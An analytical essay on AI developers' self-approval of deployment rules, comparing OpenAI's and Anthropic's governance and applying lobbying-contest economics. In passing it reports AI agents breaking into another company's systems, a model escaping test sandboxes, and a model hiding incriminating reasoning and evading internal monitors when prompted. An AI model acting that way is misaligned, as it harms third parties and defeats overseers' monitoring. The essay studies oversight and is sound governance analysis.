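# AI developers that draft and approve their own deployment rules: capture, extreme outcomes and the separation of roles

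## What does it mean to draft and approve one's own deployment rules?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems largely decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to use or sell. Their deployment rules are the conditions for using a model inside the company or releasing it to others. Many companies publish these rules in a safety framework, a policy on severe risks that lists which abilities would make a model dangerous, what protections those abilities call for, and who in the company decides. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since done the same. The company that writes the rules usually also decides whether a model meets them, and it can rewrite them.

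### One release and five powers

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier it had announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and that the protections around it were good enough for release.

The rule behind that decision is in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area it sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it added meaningfully to the risk of severe harm. A model crosses the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only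 a broad goal.

A safeguard is anything that keeps such an ability from causing harm. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, software that screens conversations for misuse, monitoring that stops a model mid-task, and limits on who gets access. At the lower threshold, "High", OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before release. At Critical, it also needs them during development and must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

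Five separate powers went into the Astra decision, and OpenAI held all of them.

In drafting the rule, the developer chose the three areas, worded the thresholds, and defined "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Another drafter could have set those figures lower.

OpenAI had to interpret words in the rule such as "many" and "hardened", and it read them rather strictly. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded from this and from benchmark results that Astra was Critical. The word "halt" left more room for interpretation. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities and would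 slow Astra's development. It had already paused some training for two weeks after an incident in July, in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smaller-scale work then went on under tighter controls, and a large training run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI declared the threshold met. Whether this counts as a halt depends on two questions that OpenAI settled itself: whether the duty starts with the suspicion or with the formal finding, and what counts as having "specified" a standard.

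OpenAI approved the model. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests that used jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's training), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI decided that this result, together with monitoring and restricted access, "sufficiently" minimised the risk. The announcement introduces this judgement with "we believe" and doesn't name a person or committee. OpenAI can also withhold approval, and has done so. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

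OpenAI could amend the rule, and it had begun to. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that it was rewriting it. Rewriting a document that dates mostly from December 2023 is sensible, but it meant that OpenAI ruled on Astra two weeks later under a text it had already said it would replace.

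Last, OpenAI verified its own compliance. On release day it published a summary of its safeguards and test results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitoring software reads, contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's did, and that the model sometimes managed to evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. Including these unflattering results suggests that OpenAI was not set on hiding bad news, but the public knows about them because OpenAI chose to measure and publish them. Williams and Freund make the same complaint about Anthropic, which sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They call this "grading its own homework".

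Developers have started to share one of their powers, verification. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Apollo Research, one of the four, says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under these terms, an assessor can tell the public that a rule was too weak or that OpenAI misread it, but cannot change the rule or stop a release.

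Economic models of rule-making divide the roles more coarsely. Drafting includes later amendments, and approval covers both putting a rule into force and declaring that an AI model has met it. An actor that both drafts and approves is a proposer-approver. These economic models don't treat interpretation as a separate role, which is a real limitation because much of the Astra case depended on it.

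### Capture where there is no regulator

People who worry about such arrangements often use the term regulatory capture, which means steering rules or their enforcement towards the interests of those regulated and away from the public's. It usually involves two parties, a public agency with a duty to the public and an industry that sways it from that duty by lobbying, by offering jobs to its officials, or by being the only source of the facts the agency needs.

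When a developer writes its own rules, there is no separate regulator to capture, and the company's commercial interest is present from the start of drafting. Calling this capture hides two practical differences. First, the usual signs of a captured agency, such as meetings with lobbyists or officials who leave for industry jobs, need not exist. Second, the standard remedy of insulating the regulator from the industry cannot work, because the company is both. "Conflict of interest" is the more exact term. The company has no public mandate to betray, although OpenAI does set itself a standard it could fail to meet by stating that its mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

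Capture in the proper sense can still happen in two ways. A safety committee inside the company may start out independent-minded but drift towards what the product side wants, and lawmakers may take a developer's draft as their model. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices line up with the Californian and European requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the base. Borrowing a good draft doesn't prove capture, but it does give the first drafter influence over public rules that wouldn't appear in any lobbying register.

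### Judging one's own cause

The classic objection to this arrangement is the legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, which holds that no one should be judge in their own case. A version of it appears in the Roman law code of the emperor Justinian. The leading English precedent, Dr. Bonham's Case of 1610, concerns a body of experts, a chartered college of physicians. The college claimed the power to fine or imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and it kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the college's censors were both judges and parties. The maxim is justified because an interested judge is more likely to get the answer wrong, and because the losing side has little reason to trust even a right answer.

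The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim a misleading half-truth that gets far too much respect, and points out how often American public law departs from it. Legislators set their own salaries and often draw their own districts. Federal judges decide lawsuits about judges' pay. Agencies write rules, prosecute people under them and then hear the cases. In *Withrow v. Larkin* the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors, bring the charges and judge them, which is close to what Coke had condemned.

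He argues in part that an impartial judge may not exist. Someone has to make the final decision, and whoever makes it also rules on the limits of their own power. If courts review what legislatures do, for example, they also decide the limits of their own authority.

The rest of Vermeule's argument concerns the drawbacks of impartiality. Outside judges take money and time. They also tend to know less, because the people with a stake in a decision have the most reason to learn about it. Giving a decision to an outsider can also weaken independence, since a president who set legislators' pay could use it to control them. Vermeule adds that impartiality can reduce what eighteenth-century writers called "energy", the readiness of an institution to act. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors, even though they might be the president's own allies, arguing that in a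 rebellion losing a day could be fatal and a legislature would take too long to convene. So Vermeule wants designers to look for the best mix of impartiality and these other goods. Often that means leaving the decision with the interested party and adding a check somewhere else. For example, James Madison worried that a majority in Congress would expel its opponents, so he left the power of expulsion with each chamber but had the Constitution require a two-thirds vote.

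Vermeule was writing about constitutions, and his reasons apply unevenly to an AI developer. Expertise applies best. When OpenAI became concerned that a public test of hacking skill was contaminated (that the model might have been trained on the material), it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and ran an unreleased model on it, which few outsiders could have done. Independence is a weaker reason. A legislature's control over its own pay protects a check on the executive, and it is hard to name a comparable public good that a company's freedom from outside approval protects, though a defender of the developers could reply that a government with a veto over models might use it for political ends. Energy is at least partly a reason against self-approval, because developers act fast to gain from release, and a deployment rule is meant to restrain that drive.

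The officials in Vermeule's examples who judge their own cases are also subject to other checks. Voters can remove legislators who overpay themselves, and Congress can impeach a president who pardons accomplices. A defence of developer self-approval based on his reasoning therefore has to identify comparable checks on the developer and show that they are effective.

### The lobbying contest and three meanings of "extreme"

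Neither the maxim nor the reply to it predicts what a self-judging rule-maker will do. A prediction requires economic models in which interest groups fight over whether a proposal passes. The most relevant one here is in *Lobbying and Compromise* (Epstein and Nitzan, 2005), which includes the minimum wage as an example.

The existing wage is the status quo, which stays in force if the proposal fails. A politician proposes a higher one. A trade union is the challenger because it gains if the proposal passes, and employers are the defender because they gain if the old wage stays. Both sides then spend money or effort on lobbying to sway the politician's decision to approve or reject the proposal. In the more realistic variant, spending more improves a side's chances without guaranteeing a win.

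In the model, how hard each side fights depends on its stake, the difference for it between winning and losing. A bigger wage rise gives the union more to win and the employers more to lose, so the employers fight harder against it. A union that could write the proposal itself would therefore ask for somewhat less than its ideal wage, because a milder demand meets weaker resistance and is more likely to pass. Economists call this strategic restraint. A politician, however, can benefit from a harder fight, because lobbying spending may reach the politician as contributions or support. Epstein and Nitzan prove that under certain conditions a politician who both drafts and approves the proposal will go further than the lobbying groups would like.

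"Extreme" can mean three things, depending on the point of comparison, and some invented figures help to distinguish them. Suppose the wage is now $10. The union would choose $14 if approval were certain, but would propose $13 if it expected opposition. The politician would choose $12 on the merits if lobbying brought no reward. The public would choose $11.

A proposal of $12.50 is then extreme by the public's standard and by the politician's own judgement of the merits, but milder than what the union would ask for. A proposal of $13.50 exceeds the union's request as well. A proposal beyond what the public would choose may come from an honest rule-maker who weighs things differently. If it goes beyond what the rule-maker would choose on the merits, lobbying has distorted the rule-maker's judgement. If it goes beyond what the lobbying groups want, the excess comes from the rule-maker's own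 incentives, so it makes little sense to blame the lobbyists for asking too much.

Most public worry about AI developers is about whether people at large, who bear much of the risk, would accept the rule that the company wrote. Epstein and Nitzan's theorem instead concerns what the lobbying groups want. It compares the proposal with the one the challenger would have made if it expected a fight, which is $13 in the example. A proposal can pass that test and still go well beyond what the public would accept.

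## Who drafts and who approves the rules at the leading AI developers?

In Epstein and Nitzan's model, one politician drafts a proposal and decides whether to approve it. In a company, several people share those jobs, and a second person's involvement matters only if that person can change the outcome. The decision-maker can ignore an adviser's opinion. A person with a veto can stop a decision, but it takes effect if they do nothing. If the rules require that person's consent, the decision can't take effect until they give it. This difference matters most for company boards, which meet only occasionally and learn about a release mainly from the executives who want it.

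Anthropic and OpenAI use all of these arrangements, in different places. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have their own safety frameworks, and how they divide the roles can't be inferred from how Anthropic and OpenAI do it.

### Anthropic: two executives propose the rules and clear the models

Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily and deals with its legal duties in separate documents.

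At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy's wording. The board of directors must approve the changes "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic created to hold the company to its mission. The Trust's role in this process is only advisory. Anthropic publishes the new text, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect.

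This covers only the policy itself. Many of Anthropic's concrete plans are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". The board and the Trust receive the Roadmap, but the policy doesn't require either to approve changes to it. Anthropic promises to try not to lower goals simply because it has failed to reach them.

Decisions about models follow a different route. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models, the protections in place and the reasons for going ahead. In-house experts draft the report, and colleagues and usually outside experts criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. After approving the report,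 they send it to the board and the Trust with the internal criticism, but neither body normally has to respond before a release goes ahead. The board could presumably still veto a release, as boards generally can, but it would have to act in time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer therefore has a part in nearly every power that OpenAI exercised over Astra. The officer helps to draft the policy, interprets it, approves development and release decisions, and receives staff reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic has limited the last of these powers. Staff can report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and a complaint about the officer's conduct must be able to reach a board member.

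In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder knows the technology and has the standing to refuse a product team, but presumably also owns a good deal of the company and gains when it grows. The policy has no rule on who appoints the officer or on the officer's financial interests, though it bars the outside experts who formally review some Risk Reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic.

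This matters more when the rules leave more room for judgement, and some leave a lot. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without that help, so someone has to estimate it. The experts who write the Risk Report discuss whether the company has crossed the threshold, and the two executives approve their answer.

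Anthropic's promises about competitors require the same kind of judgement. It has promised to delay development and release if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model of this power, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its executives would have to judge how advanced their rivals' unreleased models are, and concluding that a rival was close behind would free them to proceed.

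### When Anthropic's board and Trust must agree

The exception to executive approval concerns marginal risk, the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already create. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI models now on the market create a 2% chance of a catastrophe in a given year, and that one more release would raise it to 2.1%. The marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, which may look acceptable, but people would face the full 2.1% chance. Twenty such releases would double the original risk to 4%, even though no company had approved a large increase.

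Under version 3.4, Anthropic needs both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report only if an argument about marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This condition is narrower than the one Williams and Freund describe in version 3.0, which applied to a decision based partly on marginal risk. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk while judging industry-wide risk to be high, version 3.4 requires it to publish more analysis, including a comparison with its competitors.

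This situation may well come up. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused while the rest kept developing AI, the least careful companies would set the pace. A company that reasons this way is already comparing its own models with other companies' models.

The trigger is the weak point because Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether the argument about competitors played a major or a minor role. The Responsible Scaling Officer probably decides, since the officer makes judgement calls on interpretation. That would mean an executive helps to determine whether the executives need anyone else's consent. Anthropic's trigger for outside review is better drafted. A Risk Report on highly capable models needs outside review if the public version leaves out too much, and the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare that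 it does. The same wording would work for marginal risk.

A second gap affects models that Anthropic releases between Risk Reports. If such a model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public, the company publishes a separate analysis. But the consent requirement applies to Risk Reports, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether it also covers these analyses. The only sign-off the policy clearly requires for a release between reports is the officer's. A company acting in good faith would probably still ask the board and the Trust if the case for release rested heavily on what competitors were doing, but it could also read the policy as not requiring this.

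The board could also remove the Trust's right to consent by amending the document that contains it, and would only have to consult the Trust first. So far, changes have expanded the Trust's role, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave it more say over outside review. The main deterrent to a hostile amendment is the Trust's power over the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes this power, based on the registration statement that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The Trust elects, and can remove, directors who hold a majority of the authorised board seats, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The seven co-founders get 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

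In a serious dispute the Trust could replace directors, and the new board could then refuse an amendment or look for another chief executive. This power is strong but slow to use, so it suits a lasting disagreement about how Anthropic treats risk better than one about a model due out next week.

The trustees have less reason than the founders to favour a release because, according to Anthropic (2026), they hold no equity in the company. In July the Trust itself chose a new member, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, and lists the national security expert Richard Fontaine as another trustee. These appear to be independent-minded appointments, but the trustees still depend on Anthropic for much of what they know about an unreleased model,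 which is the problem of expertise that Vermeule raised about outside judges.

Anthropic doesn't claim that its arrangement is the best possible. In the policy, it recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Anthropic's executives would then no longer make the final decision on a model.

### OpenAI: executives decide on advice

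Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what protections a model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee then "provides oversight" of these decisions.

For Astra, this means that the advisory group should have recommended safeguards and the leadership should have decided whether to approve them. The release announcement doesn't reveal whether the leadership followed the advice. When an advisory body's recommendations stay private, the public cannot distinguish a company that always listens to its advisers from one that overrules them when a launch is at stake.

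OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law and dated May 2026, explains in more detail how the company judges a model. Staff first run tests with a performance level fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a new risk tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. The company also gathers evidence from experts who try to misuse the model and, in some cases, from outside testers. It then reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment". If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model without more protections. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail, drawing on recommendations from the advisory group and, "as available and appropriate", from outside experts.

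OpenAI has sometimes been cautious at this stage, treating models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. But it can also err in the other direction. It wasn't running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. Nothing in that account suggests that commercial interest caused the mistake, and an outside approver relying on the same tests might have made it too. Separating the roles helps against bias, but it helps much less when whoever is judging lacks good evidence.

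OpenAI also made a rule outside its published framework when it responded to the break-in. The rule requires monitoring whenever OpenAI uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI put the rule into force while it was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Few people outside the company would object to the speed, because the rule is stricter than what came before, but executives who can tighten a rule by announcement may be able to relax it the same way.

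Peters's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's board committee had the authority to delay model launches over safety concerns. This power is a veto, since a launch goes ahead unless the committee steps in. Its value therefore depends on how early the committee hears about a problem and from whom.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows many people to propose amendments, including the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chiefs of information security and compliance, the general counsel and the executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the company needs. Material changes go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the European Union. OpenAI calls this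 its "update and approval process", but it doesn't name anyone who approves changes or require the committee to see them before they take effect. OpenAI publishes a list of the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days of the update, whereas Anthropic publishes a new version by the day it takes effect.

These steps apply to the document OpenAI wrote for regulators. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

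It is unclear how far OpenAI has got with rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, and said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". That framework may be the replacement OpenAI promised in August, or a separate document about training. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by mid-November, so the April 2025 version seems to remain in force.

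### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Advisers and executives both depend on the people who measure what a model can do. At OpenAI, the preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost their job. The company described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public.

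OpenAI disputes this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson replied on 18 August, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, added OpenAI's reply to the article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing.

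Both sides accept that different senior people now look after different risks, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. Constantin objected in the original article that no single team now saw all the risks. OpenAI's reply partly answers that objection, because one executive receives all of the work, but an executive who oversees several groups is not the same as a team whose only job is to look for catastrophic risks. Specialists inside other teams may understand the models better, but they may also find it harder to deliver bad news if the managers around them want to release the models.

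The dispute also affects drafting, because the head of preparedness is one of the people who can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The spokesperson's statement doesn't mention that post. If the head of preparedness no longer has a team, OpenAI has less specialist support for drafting its rules, even though the written procedure is the same.

### The two procedures side by side

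At both companies, executives who can propose a rule also decide whether a model meets it. The companies differ most clearly in who must agree to changes to the rule.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes changes to the framework | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | For the Frontier Governance Framework: the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership, and the heads of safety, preparedness, security, compliance and legal |
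| Who approves changes | The board must consent; the Trust advises | For the Frontier Governance Framework: no named approver; the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish subsidiary's board oversee material changes |
| Who judges whether a model crosses a threshold | In-house experts draft the finding; the chief executive and the officer approve it | The company makes a "holistic judgment" from tests and expert evidence |
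| Who signs off a release | The chief executive and the officer; the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can overrule | The board, through its general authority over executives; the Trust indirectly, by replacing directors | The Safety and Security Committee, which could delay launches as of 2024 |
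| Who appoints these people | The Trust elects a majority of directors and chose its own new member in July 2026; the policy has no rule on who appoints the officer | The advisory group consists of OpenAI's own leaders; the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation |

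## How can a rule-maker that both proposes and approves go further than the groups lobbying it?

Like the politician in Epstein and Nitzan's model, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI both propose and approve policy. The model's main result, published in *Public Choice* in 2006, went against much of the earlier theory, because several well-known models had found that lobbying pulls policy towards a compromise.

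### Why lobbying often leads to compromise

In 1996 the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman published a model in which interest groups offer election candidates different payments for different policies. For example, a farm lobby might promise $1 million for a small tariff on imported food and $3 million for a large one. In the model, candidates care only about winning. Money helps a campaign, but a high tariff loses votes, so a candidate settles between what the voters want and what the lobby wants.

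Whether that counts as moderation depends on which position it is compared with. Felli and Merlo (2003), in *Endogenous Lobbying*, describe Grossman and Helpman's result as a compromise, but they also list it among models in which lobbying makes policy relatively extreme. Both descriptions are fair, because the policy lies between the voters' position and the lobby's more extreme one.

Felli and Merlo reach a stronger conclusion in their model, where the final policy is never extreme. Policies lie on a line from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, with one lobby at each end and one in the centre. Citizens decide whether to stand for office, voters elect one of the candidates, and the winner picks which lobbies to bargain with. Each chosen lobby pays what the change in policy is worth to it. A winner with strong views therefore earns the most from opponents, because they have the most to gain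 from a change in policy.

If the winner's ideal policy is 0.8 and the winner values money as much as the lobbies do, Felli and Merlo's formulas imply that the winner does best to bargain with the left and centre lobbies and exclude the right-wing one, which would want compensation for any move to the left. The resulting policy is about −0.07, almost exactly in the middle. Felli and Merlo cite research showing that interest groups often lobby legislators who disagree with them, which is some evidence for this pattern. The result depends on letting citizens decide for themselves whether to run, which other models leave out.

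In both models a group pays for a particular policy, so the politician earns money by moving towards the group that pays. The groups in Epstein and Nitzan's model pay for a better chance of winning a policy contest, and the loser doesn't get its money back. A politician who benefits from that spending can profit from the disagreement itself.

Disagreement can also help an extreme position win votes. Epstein and Nitzan summarise a 1998 model by Amihai Glazer, Mark Gradstein and Kai Konrad, in which a government gains votes by adopting a policy that its rival would probably reverse. Suppose a voter values the opposition's programme at $200 more than the government's, but the disruption from reversing current policy would cost her $300. She can safely vote for the opposition if the government's policy is moderate, because the opposition would leave it alone. If the policy is extreme, the opposition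 would reverse it, so she does better to keep the government she likes less. Glazer and his co-authors' examples include the poll tax in Britain under Margaret Thatcher and the Republican Party's stand against abortion.

That explanation requires an election and a policy that is expensive to undo. Epstein and Nitzan's explanation requires neither, but it does require a rule-maker who gains when others lobby.

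### The players and the order of moves

The politician first announces a proposal, knowing what both groups want and predicting how they will lobby over it. The challenger, which wants the proposal to pass, and the defender of the status quo then decide how much to spend. Finally, the politician approves or rejects the proposal. The contest success function gives the probability of approval based on how much each group spends.

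In the simplest version, each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the challenger spends $2 million and the defender $3 million, the proposal has a 40% chance of passing. Economists call this a lottery contest because each dollar works like a ticket. A group's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its stake, minus what it spends.

Each group keeps spending until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of extra chance. Epstein and Nitzan, in *Contestable Policies*, a later survey of this work, derive what happens when both groups do this. They spend in proportion to their stakes, so the chance of approval is the challenger's stake divided by the sum of the two stakes. Total outlays are

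(challenger's stake × defender's stake) ÷ (challenger's stake + defender's stake).

For example, if the challenger has $10 million at stake and the defender has $15 million, the challenger spends $2.4 million and the defender spends $3.6 million. Together they spend $6 million, and the proposal passes 40% of the time.

The politician controls this spending indirectly, because the proposal affects both stakes. Epstein and Nitzan assume that both grow as the proposal moves from the status quo towards the challenger's ideal policy.

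The politician cares about two things. One is welfare, which the model measures as the sum of the groups' expected payoffs. The other is lobbying outlays, some of which may reach the politician. The objective is a weighted average:

a × (the groups' expected payoffs) + (1 − a) × (total outlays).

The weight *a* runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the politician cares only about welfare, and at 0, only about outlays. Epstein and Nitzan build on an earlier model of price-setting, *Political Culture and Monopoly Price Determination* (2002), which calls the weight on welfare a measure of political culture. That model also allows for governments that regard lobbying as harmful and want less of it.

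This idea of welfare is narrow because it leaves out anyone who belongs to neither group, however much the policy affects them. The model also treats each group as a single actor that has already persuaded its members to contribute, which is more plausible for a company than for millions of scattered consumers.

### Why leave the decision open?

If a politician simply announced the decision, nobody would have a reason to lobby. To collect lobbying outlays, the politician has to keep both sides believing they might win. *The Politics of Randomness* (Epstein and Nitzan, 2002) analyzes when this is worth doing.

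The same stakes of $10 million and $15 million show the trade-off. A politician who decides on the merits rejects the proposal, because the defender has more at stake, and values that outcome at 15*a*. If the politician leaves the decision open, the groups spend $6 million between them. The challenger wins 40% of the time, so the winner's stake averages $13 million, which leaves the groups with $7 million after their spending. The politician values this at 7*a* + 6(1 − *a*), or 6 + *a*. When *a* is 0.4, leaving the decision open is worth 6.4 and rejecting the proposal is worth 6. When *a* is 0.45, the figures are 6.45 and 6.75, so the politician prefers to decide on the merits. The two options are equally good when *a* is about 0.43.

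A politician with *a* above 0.5 never gains from leaving the decision open. Each dollar of lobbying is a loss to the groups, which the politician weights by *a*, and an addition to outlays, which the politician weights by 1 − *a*. The politician therefore gains from that dollar only if *a* is below 0.5. Even then, the contest has another drawback, because the side with less at stake sometimes wins. Epstein and Nitzan show that the politician always gains from an open contest when *a* is below a third, both in the simple lottery and in a contest that the higher spender always wins.

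Münster (2005) points out in *Lobbying contests with endogenous policy proposals* that the politician can keep only loose track of the groups' spending instead of tossing a coin, because the bigger spender then can't be sure of winning. A public official who says that all options remain on the table may have a similar effect.

This reasoning works only if the politician can commit in advance to an uncertain decision. Once both groups have spent their money, the politician has nothing more to gain from uncertainty and should just pick the side with more at stake. If the groups expected that, they wouldn't lobby in the first place. A politician who deals with the same groups year after year might be able to commit, since one who always ignored lobbying would soon receive none. But the model covers a single decision and doesn't show how a reputation for responding to lobbying would arise.

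A well-meaning rule-maker may also have good reasons to keep a decision open. Epstein and Nitzan acknowledge that some lobbying supplies information. If each side has to produce evidence to win, the contest could improve the decision, so even a politician who cared only about welfare might want one. A rule-maker that hasn't committed to an answer therefore doesn't necessarily want lobbying money.

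### What the theorem claims

Epstein and Nitzan argue that the politician will propose a more extreme policy than the restrained one the challenger would request if it expected a fight, provided that two conditions hold. First, a more extreme proposal must increase the groups' total spending, at least around the policy that the politician chooses. Second, the politician must care enough about that spending relative to the groups' payoffs. If the politician gives spending enough weight, the proposal can even go beyond the challenger's ideal, which is the policy it would choose if nobody could oppose it.

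The politician gains from fighting between the groups, and can get more of it by proposing a policy slightly more extreme than the challenger's ideal. A small move away from that ideal hardly matters to the challenger, who stays about as keen as before. But the defender loses more with every step away from the status quo, and so fights harder against the more extreme proposal.

In the lottery contest, total outlays are always still rising at the challenger's ideal if the defender's stake is still growing there. This follows from the formula for total outlays, which gives a higher total when one stake stays constant and the other rises. A politician who cares only about outlays will therefore always go further than the challenger's ideal.

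### The price of a monopoly

Epstein and Nitzan illustrate the theorem with a monopoly whose price the politician sets. Demand is p = 1 − q, where p is the price and q the quantity sold. Nobody buys at a price of 1, half the possible customers buy at 0.5, and everyone buys at 0. Production costs nothing, so the status quo is the competitive price of 0. The firm is the challenger, and consumers defend the status quo.

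If the politician approves a price p, the firm earns p on each of the 1 − p units it sells, so its stake is a profit of p(1 − p). The consumers' stake is p − p²/2, which is the extra money paid by those who still buy plus the loss to those who no longer do. At a price of 0.5, the firm stands to gain 0.25 and consumers to lose 0.375.

Epstein and Nitzan report that the firm's profit is highest at a price of 0.5 and that total lobbying outlays are highest at about 0.575. The other figures in the table are calculated from their formulas for the lottery contest.

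| | What the firm would propose if it expected a fight | The firm's ideal | What maximises outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.371 | 0.500 | 0.575 |
| Firm's stake | 0.233 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| Consumers' stake | 0.302 | 0.375 | 0.410 |
| Firm's outlay | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| Consumers' outlay | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.096 |
| Total outlays | 0.132 | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| Chance of approval | 44% | 40% | 37% |
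| Firm's expected gain, after lobbying costs | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

The firm would strategically hold back, proposing 0.371 rather than its ideal of 0.5. A politician acting on the firm's behalf who cared only about outlays would propose 0.575, and the firm's expected gain would then be almost a quarter lower than with its own proposal.

All the extra spending between 0.5 and 0.575 comes from the consumers. The firm spends slightly less, because its stake has begun to shrink and its chances have worsened. So the politician goes past the firm's ideal to alarm the consumers. This depends on consumers being able to organise. If they can't pay for a bigger campaign when the threat grows, the politician has no reason to go past 0.5.

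Raising the price from 0.371 to 0.5 increases outlays by about 14%, but raising it further to 0.575 adds only 2%. A politician who risked even a slight loss of public support by exceeding the firm's ideal would probably stop there. Waste grows much faster than outlays. When the price rises, consumers lose more than the firm gains, because some of them stop buying something that costs nothing to make. Allowing for the chance of rejection, the expected loss from this roughly doubles, from about 0.030 at the firm's own proposal to 0.062 at the price that maximises outlays.

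### A problem in the proof

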